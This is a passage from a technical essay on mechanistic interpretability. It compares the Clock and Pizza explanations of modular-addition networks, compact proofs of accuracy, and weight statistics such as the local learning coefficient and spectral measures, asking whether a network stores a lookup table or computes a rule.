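3. Compare the result with the position of each answer c, which gives the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The name comes from the second step. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the points nearest that line form two opposite slices.

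The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor is 1 when a and b are equal and close to 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and its direction is hard to determine. At p = 113 and frequency 14, for example, 100 + 20 and 58 + 62 both give 7. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 on both pairs, while the Pizza gives it 0.96 on the first and 0.014 on the second. Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. But if a Pizza network used the reference transformer's five frequencies equally, the right answer to 58 + 62 would lead by only about 0.25, compared with 2.41 for the Clock.

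### Measures that separate them

*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the right answer's score depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of this score among pairs with the same a − b, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result should be low for a Pizza network and high for a Clock network. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

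*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and to the same changes in the embedding of b. The Pizza starts by adding the two embeddings, so the responses should match. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, so they need not match. The similarity was 99.4% with fixed attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention.

In the network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues also kept only one circle of the embedding. The Pizza formula then explained 99.2% of the variance in all 205,379 scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

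A lookup table would look like a Clock on both measures. If the table's scores for the right answers vary at random, knowing a − b does not help predict them, so its distance irrelevance is close to 1. In the hand-built table network, the score for the right answer responds to the entry for a in one input and the entry for b in the other, so the two responses match only when a = b. Low distance irrelevance is therefore some evidence against a table, but a high value is evidence for the Clock only if we already know that the network computes with circles.

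When Zhong and colleagues varied the amount of attention, networks with little of it mostly used the Pizza and networks with a lot mostly used the Clock, with a clear boundary between them. Wider networks needed more attention to use the Clock, and one very wide network used the Pizza even with ordinary attention. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that answered every held-out pair correctly had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

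The label can also depend on which part of a network we examine. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with fixed attention. The complete scores of their main example fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with R² values (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 and 0.86. The contribution of the absolute values alone fitted the Pizza formula better, at 0.99 against 0.85. They traced the difference to weaker waves in the hidden units, at twice each unit's main frequency. These waves raise the right answer's score when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza is weakest. The network therefore uses the Pizza with a correction that makes its outputs look like those of a Clock.

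### Networks that combine permutations

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects, where the order of each pair matters. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, compared two earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which has one hidden layer of ReLU units:

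- Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. It then scores each possible answer by how well it matches the product. This resembles the Clock, with matrices in place of angles.
- Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed that each hidden unit checks whether the answer belongs to a particular set, such as the 24 permutations that send object 2 to position 3. If the answer is outside the set, the unit can raise the scores of all the permutations outside it.

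Wu and colleagues found that both descriptions were correct about single units but did not explain how the units work together. In their account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors. For the four-dimensional matrices that these networks learn most often, the set has five vectors, and the network needs a hidden unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs. The units' combined score for an answer then depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one.

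This also explained why the networks learn one family of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of vectors for the rarer family has ten members, so a complete circuit for it needs 100 units, compared with 25 for the more common family.

Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by intervening on the network, and the results were compatible with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where they knew the explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence for an explanation if other plausible explanations predict the same result.

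### One template for the Clock and the Pizza

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

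A prime such as 113 has no smaller divisors to use this way, but waves can do something similar. For the sum 100 + 20, the wave of frequency 14 gives scores above 0.99 to the correct answer, 7, and also to 15 and 23, which narrows the answer to a group of regularly spaced numbers. The wave of frequency 52 gives negative scores to 15 and 23. The paper calls such groups *approximate cosets* and argues that a network finds the answer by intersecting them. The number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

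The paper compares the Clock and the Pizza to different machine code for the same program. Whether we call them one algorithm or two depends on the level of description. The proposal still excludes the hand-built table network, because that network's units each respond to a single number in each position, not to a regularly spaced group. So we can still distinguish a table from a rule even if we count the Clock and the Pizza as the same rule.

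### Thousands of explanations for a task with four inputs

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched in two ways for every explanation that fits a network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The task has only four possible input pairs.

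The first search found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone. On average, about 536 ways of reading a part's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, agreed with the units' activity. The total across all 85 parts was 45,543.

In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing those units always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The criterion resembles the revision test that Davies proposed for speakers, and passing such a test does not guarantee that an explanation is the only one that fits.

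When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Looking for the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but this effect levelled off after four gates.

I think these results are less discouraging for modular addition than they look. XOR has only four inputs, and its intermediate steps are either 0 or 1, so an explanation has very few values to match. An explanation of the reference transformer has to fit 12,769 pairs, and an intermediate total has 113 possible values. Many of the competing explanations of XOR also differ only in which unit represents which gate, which would not change whether we call a network a table. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 sufficient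 sub-networks in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, so a larger task does not by itself remove the problem.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control a network. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian form of classical mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. But anyone who wants to know how a particular network works needs a stricter way to compare explanations.

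### Proofs that take fewer steps than checking every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps prove that the network is accurate. A proof here is a program that computes a minimum accuracy from the weights, plus an argument that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

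Running the network on every input is one such proof. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no information about how the network works, and it treats each input separately, as a lookup table does. To get a useful guarantee with fewer operations, the program must use structure in the weights that covers many inputs at once.

Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible lists. The networks have one attention head and no hidden units. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy the number that receives the most attention. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that use different amounts of this explanation. These are five of them, with the guaranteed accuracy averaged over the networks:

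| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only simpler lists ("cubic") | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the full explanation ("sub-cubic") | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without one averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Use rougher approximations of two components | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the values that we would still have to observe if the explanation were correct. For the first proof, these are all 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million lists.

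The cubic proof uses the fact that this type of network must be correct on a list of four different numbers if it is correct on certain lists of the same length that use only those numbers and contain at most three different ones. The sub-cubic proofs also use what Gross and colleagues learned about the attention head. Where checking how two components interact would take too many operations, these proofs assume the worst case for both at once, even if the two worst cases never occur together. This lowers the guarantee.

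A short proof does not by itself rule out a lookup table, because a table can have structure too. At p = 113, the hand-built table network has about 4.3 million weights. A program could read each weight once and confirm that every pair has its own unit, connected to the right answer. This would guarantee 100% accuracy with roughly 12,769 times fewer operations than running the network on all 12,769 pairs. A proof is evidence for the structure it relies on, which is a table in this case but could be waves in another.

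### Comparing explanations by their guarantees

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare explanations of the permutation networks. Their program works as follows:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network from the trained weights.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the largest possible difference between the scores of the idealised network and those of the real one.
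4. It counts a pair as correct only if the lead is larger than this difference.

In their own explanation, the idealised network's score for an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. The right answer's lead is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, and the program needs to run the idealised network only once.

They trained 100 networks. The program based on the sets of Stander and colleagues could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, and at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Their program took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

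The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks whose proofs failed did not fit their explanation. Some lacked units for certain pairs of vectors, for example. Among the 55 networks without such faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore revealed networks that the researchers did not yet understand, even though all 100 had the properties that the two earlier explanations described.

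A good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose how to turn the idea of Stander and colleagues into a program, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, so the explanation could be partly right and still yield a guarantee of 0%.

### The hidden layer as numerical integration

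Zhong and colleagues ran the hidden layer of a Pizza network on every pair of inputs and established that it doubles angles. That part of their explanation was a kind of table, because they recorded what the layer does for each input without explaining why. Yip and colleagues replaced the table with a formula.

They trained transformers with fixed attention and 512 hidden units on addition modulo 59. Each unit mostly uses one frequency, and has an input phase φ that shifts its wave sideways. Its output phase is almost exactly 2φ. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, its contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

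ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ).

The phases of the units with the same frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, where each unit supplies one rectangle. The exact area, over all phases from −π to π, is

(2/3) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the score that the Pizza algorithm needs. The sum over the units gives the same result as multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b, so no unit has to do that multiplication.

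Yip and colleagues then calculated how far the rectangles could be from the true area. They set aside a linear part of ReLU that adds nothing to the integral, which leaves a curve whose slope is never steeper than 2. The curve's height within a rectangle can therefore differ from its height at φ by at most twice the distance from φ. Adding up these limits gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c. The number of steps in the calculation is proportional to the 512 units plus the 59 answers, a smaller total than the 3,481 pairs.

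In Yip and colleagues' main network, the bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70% for the four key frequencies, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. A bound below 100% is enough to show that the formula is informative about every pair. They repeated the analysis on 150 other networks. In 100 of the 151, the input and output of every unit shared the same main frequency. Those 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the errors were below 10% for 82% of them.

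These results are evidence against the possibility that a network uses waves only to identify a and b, and then looks up the answer. Such a network would not need output phases that are twice the input phases, or phases that are spread evenly. In the networks that fit the formula, a few numbers per unit describe what the hidden layer does for all pairs, with no separate entry for each pair. Because the evidence comes from the weights, it would be available even if training had covered the whole grid. However, it applies to the Pizza networks that Yip and colleagues studied. The reference transformer multiplies partly with its attention heads, so its hidden layer would need its own analysis.

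### Loose bounds and ingenious proofs

The guarantees become loose when a proof has to allow for small errors adding up. In the networks of Gross and colleagues, the product of three weight matrices determines how much attention each number receives. This product is very close to a simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up.

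This problem could get worse with size, because larger networks have more components whose errors can combine. The networks of Gross and colleagues had a single attention head, and those of Wu and colleagues had one hidden layer. Neither team obtained such guarantees for a language model. A full-coverage network on a small grid is a much easier case. Checking all 12,769 pairs takes little compute, so a short proof is useful there for the evidence it gives about the network's method.

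Another objection is that the quality of a proof depends on its writer's skill. The averaging trick in the table above raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations and the same number of unexplained values. By those two measures, Gross and colleagues understood the networks equally well in both cases. The trick partly relied on their understanding, since it works because some components hardly vary with one of their inputs, which they knew from studying the network. Still, if two teams propose different explanations, one explanation may get a higher guarantee because its team is better at writing proofs. A fair comparison would let each team write the proof for its own explanation.

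*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess explanations found by other methods, so these proofs cannot help with an algorithm that nobody has thought of. If no one can find a short proof for a network trained on the whole grid, the network may have stored a table, or it may use a rule that nobody has identified, like those of the non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues could not explain.

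## Weight statistics that need no known algorithm

Fourier tests and compact proofs work only if someone has already guessed the rule that a network uses. Some researchers instead calculate a number from the weights without assuming a rule, and claim that it separates networks that memorise from networks that generalise. They calibrate this number against accuracy on held-out data. The memorising networks in these comparisons had stored only the training part of a task. To apply the calibration to a network trained on every input, we need some reason to think that a table of the whole domain would look like those partial tables.

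### Weight norm

The weight norm is easy to calculate but has no natural threshold. If we double every weight in one of Gromov's networks for modular addition, the norm doubles and the scores grow eightfold, but the answers stay the same. We therefore have to compare networks whose correct answers outscore the others by the same margin. Even then, a single network's norm is an unreliable guide to its method, as the results of Varma and colleagues showed.

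Without weight decay, the weight norm may not move in the expected direction. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training images, while the weight norm kept growing. After about a million steps, test accuracy fell again although training accuracy stayed perfect, a stage they call *anti-grokking*. In a run with smaller starting weights, reported in 2026, the norm averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 after the collapse. Between the first two stages the norm changed by only 4%, while average test accuracy rose from 49% to 89%.

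When training covers every pair, the weight norm alone gives little evidence of whether a network uses a lookup table or an algorithm. An experimenter would have to compare it with the norms of networks that use a known method and have the same architecture, training recipe and margin.

### The local learning coefficient

A more elaborate measure comes from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings produce the same outputs. Take all the weight settings near a trained network whose loss is within ε of the network's own loss, and call their volume V(ε). For small ε,

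V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c and m are constants. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). It measures how quickly the volume shrinks as we tolerate less extra loss.

Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4), which is larger for small ε, and λ is 1/4. Adding a second weight that doesn't affect the loss leaves λ unchanged. In general, 2λ is an effective number of weights, which can be far below the actual number.

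In Bayesian inference with n training examples, the most probable solution is the one with the lowest n × loss + λ log n, where λ is the LLC. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller λ is more probable. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. They acknowledge that ordinary training is not Bayesian, so the theory doesn't predict when a network will make this move.

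Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with thousands of weights, so a program takes small random steps around the trained weights and estimates the LLC from the average rise in loss. The estimate can depend on the program's settings. For addition modulo 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes choosing two of these settings by trying 25 combinations.

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC in networks with 1,024 squared units trained on addition modulo 53, averaging over 100 seeds. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy barely changed. It closely followed the validation loss, although they estimated it from the training pairs alone.

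This calibration applies within a training run and doesn't give a threshold for a finished network. For a fixed p, Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width eventually generalised. A wide network that computes the rule could therefore have a higher LLC than a narrow one that stores answers.

Their formulas do not settle which solution should have the lower LLC either. For K hidden units, they give an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 for a generalising network and at most pK/2 for a memorising one. At p = 53 and K = 1,024, these come to 80,896 and 27,136, but their account of grokking requires the generalising network to have the lower LLC. The two values are not directly comparable, because the second formula treats the input weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. The first is also a reference value that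 trained networks may fall below. The evidence that the LLC drops during grokking therefore comes from the experiments.

An experimenter could compute the LLC throughout training on the complete grid, since the estimate needs only training pairs. A peak followed by a fall would suggest that the network had moved to a simpler solution, but that solution could be a lookup table that had begun to use a + b = b + a. A network that learned the rule immediately might show no peak.

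### Loss curvature

A simpler way to estimate how much the weights can change without harm is to measure the curvature of the loss. The *Hessian* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its *trace* is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. A low trace means the network is in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. A long-standing hypothesis is that networks in flat regions generalise better.

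The curvature of the loss can change without any change in the network's behaviour. For example, a single squared unit with input weight w and output weight v has output v × w². If the target is 1 and the loss is ½(vw² − 1)², the settings w = 1, v = 1 and w = 2, v = ¼ both give exactly 1, but the trace of the Hessian is 5 for the first and 17 for the second. The LLC is 1/2 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates for the weights.

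In the networks for p = 53, Cullen and colleagues estimated the trace using 100 random vectors. Like the LLC, the trace peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. After training and validation accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. They suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that mattered. Because the trace rose in networks that had already generalised, a high trace in a network trained on the whole grid is not evidence of a lookup table.

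### Heavy-tailed spectra

Prakash and Martin's preferred measure uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N for each weight matrix W with N rows. These eigenvalues show how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. If the entries of a large matrix are random and independent, the eigenvalues fill a band with sharp edges. Training usually stretches the upper end of this band into a tail, where the density of eigenvalues at size x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 2, eigenvalues ten times as large are 100 times as rare, and at α = 4 they are 10,000 times as rare.

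According to the theory behind the measure, α above about 5 or 6 indicates a nearly random layer, α = 2 is ideal, and α below 2 indicates overfitting. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, tested the measure on a transformer with the same dimensions as the reference network for addition modulo 113. They also counted *correlation traps*, which they found by shuffling the entries of each matrix and looking for eigenvalues far outside the band expected from random entries.

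| Stage | Average α, digit images | Average α, addition | Held-out accuracy, addition | Traps per layer, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 4.0 | 4.10 | 40% | 0 |
| Grokking | 2.9 | 2.02 | 97% | 0 |
| After the collapse | 1.1 | 3.89 | 68% | 4.88 |

For addition, α was near 2 when the network generalised and near 4 when it did not. But after the collapse, α moved in opposite directions in the two tasks, falling below 2 on the digit images and rising again on addition. The traps don't help distinguish a lookup table from a rule, because none appeared before or during grokking. They indicate a different fault, which a few extreme weights can produce. According to Prakash and Martin's calculation for large matrices, one weight about 28 times the typical size would be enough in a layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs.

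Prakash and Martin also warn that α is hard to fit on addition, because the whole spectrum follows a power law, not just the tail. They interpret this as strong overfitting at every stage, and call the grokked network's state "rule-based memorization". The network's other properties fit the wave algorithm better. At the grokked checkpoint they examined most closely, the network answered every held-out pair correctly. Three frequencies accounted for 89% of the power in its embedding, compared with 28% before grokking and 12% after the collapse.

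Interpreting α is difficult here because the eigenvalues of idealised networks have no tail. An embedding with five equally strong waves has ten equal eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. The input weights of the hand-built table network at p = 113 have 224 equal eigenvalues, one twice as large and one equal to zero. An α fitted to a trained network therefore describes how far its weights depart from both ideals.

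α doesn't depend on the order in which we list the numbers, so it could be used on an operation whose natural order nobody knows. The calibration on addition would also apply at full coverage if a transformer that had memorised the complete grid had an α near 4. A reasonable first check would be to train a transformer on a complete grid of random answers and measure its α.

### Eigenvectors of the tangent kernel

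The *empirical tangent kernel* compares two inputs by how they depend on the weights. For one output f, it is

K(x, x′) = Σ_w (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w),

where the sum runs over all the weights. If a small training step raises f on input x, K(x, x′) is proportional to how much the same step changes f on x′. The kernel therefore measures how far a correction to one answer spreads to others, much like Davies's revision test for speakers. In the hand-built table network, no hidden unit is active on two different pairs, so K is zero between them. A network that computes with waves uses the same units for many pairs, so a correction spreads widely.

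The eigenvectors of the kernel are patterns over the inputs, and training most easily changes those with the largest eigenvalues. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculated the eigenvectors for a network with 512 units with squared activations that had learned addition modulo 29 from 70% of the pairs. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th. At p = 29, each family of waves (in a, in b, in a + b or in a − b) has 28 members, so each block of 56 was the right size for two families.

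Lin then measured how much of each family lay within each block, on a scale where 28 means all of it. The first block scored 27.54 for the waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 for the waves in a + b, while random directions scored about 1.8. In a one-layer transformer that used two key frequencies, the leading eigenvectors of several layers scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 for waves at those frequencies.

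The first block was present before training, so it isn't evidence of learning. With one-hot inputs, part of the kernel is zero unless two pairs share a or b, and this pattern alone produces waves in a and in b. The second block overlapped little with the waves in a + b at the start, but the overlap rose during training. It rose fastest around the time held-out accuracy began to climb, so Lin calibrated this part of the result against generalisation.

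The second block is also promising for a network trained on every pair. A complete table passes the Fourier tests on a network's scores, but the kernel depends on how the weights produce those scores. In the hand-built table network, each pair is its own eigenvector, so there is no block of waves in a + b. A trained table that shared units between pairs might have such a block, and a control network that had memorised a complete grid would show whether it does.

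Calculating the eigenvectors doesn't require knowing the network's algorithm, but recognising them as waves did. Lin also tried the method on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model whose algorithms are unknown. For 13 of 14 grammatical features, such as whether the next word is a noun, the best eigenvectors matched the feature better than a standard statistical summary of the activations did. Lin points out that these results are correlations. No experiment has changed an eigenvector's pattern to see whether the model's answers change.

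### The smallest network at each p

Counting a network's weights does not require interpreting them. The hand-built counting network has about 10p weights, which at p = 113 is 1,133 weights, or 36,256 bits at 32 bits each. A trained network of this size with a perfect score could not contain the complete table, or the half-size table that uses a + b = b + a, even if training could use every bit.

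The wave algorithm is also small if it uses few frequencies. By Kunin and colleagues' count of six squared units per frequency, five frequencies need 30 units, which have 10,170 weights at p = 113. For a fixed number of frequencies, the number of weights grows in proportion to p. The largest-margin network that Morwani and colleagues described uses every frequency and has 4(p − 1) units, which gives it about 12p² weights. So even in networks that add with waves, the number of weights can grow as fast as the size of a table.

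Training finds networks that are much larger than the smallest possible ones. In Song and Ye's modular division experiments, the smallest networks that succeeded on both the training half and the held-out half were slightly below the size needed to store the training half, at both p = 113 and p = 139. That storage size is about 55,000 weights at p = 113 and 87,000 at p = 139, an increase of 58%. With its width fixed, their transformer would have grown by only about 4%, to handle the larger vocabulary.

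The smallest successful networks therefore seem to have grown at roughly the rate expected of a lookup table, although they answered the held-out half correctly. The growth rate alone would have wrongly suggested that they stored a table. Fast growth is only weak evidence for a table, because training may need spare capacity to find a rule within the 5,000 epochs that Song and Ye allowed.

Song and Ye's timings are more informative. For networks with P weights, they fitted the number of epochs needed to generalise on division as

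8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11).

For p = 113 and 227,000 weights, about the size of the reference transformer, this formula gives roughly 110 epochs to learn the rule. The other formula gives about 2,800 epochs to memorise the complete table, so if both formulas applied to a network trained on the whole grid, the network would learn the rule long before it could store every answer. For the half-size table, the memorising formula gives about 180 epochs, which is much closer to the time needed for the rule.

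The formulas also imply that a larger p favours the rule over a table, since the table takes up more of a network's capacity while generalising takes slightly fewer epochs. Song and Ye predicted that above p ≈ 168, no network size would grok in every run. Some sizes still grokked in every run at p = 173, 181 and 191. But of 190 runs at p = 199, across 19 network sizes, 157 reached high held-out accuracy no later than they fitted the training pairs, and only 30 definitely memorised first.

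These timings come from two-layer transformers trained on half the pairs, and Song and Ye found that the formulas must be recalibrated for each task and training recipe. An experimenter could repeat the measurements with the recipe used on the complete grid, timing how long networks take to memorise random answers and to generalise to held-out pairs. That would show which solution the recipe tends to reach first, but a particular network could still be an exception.
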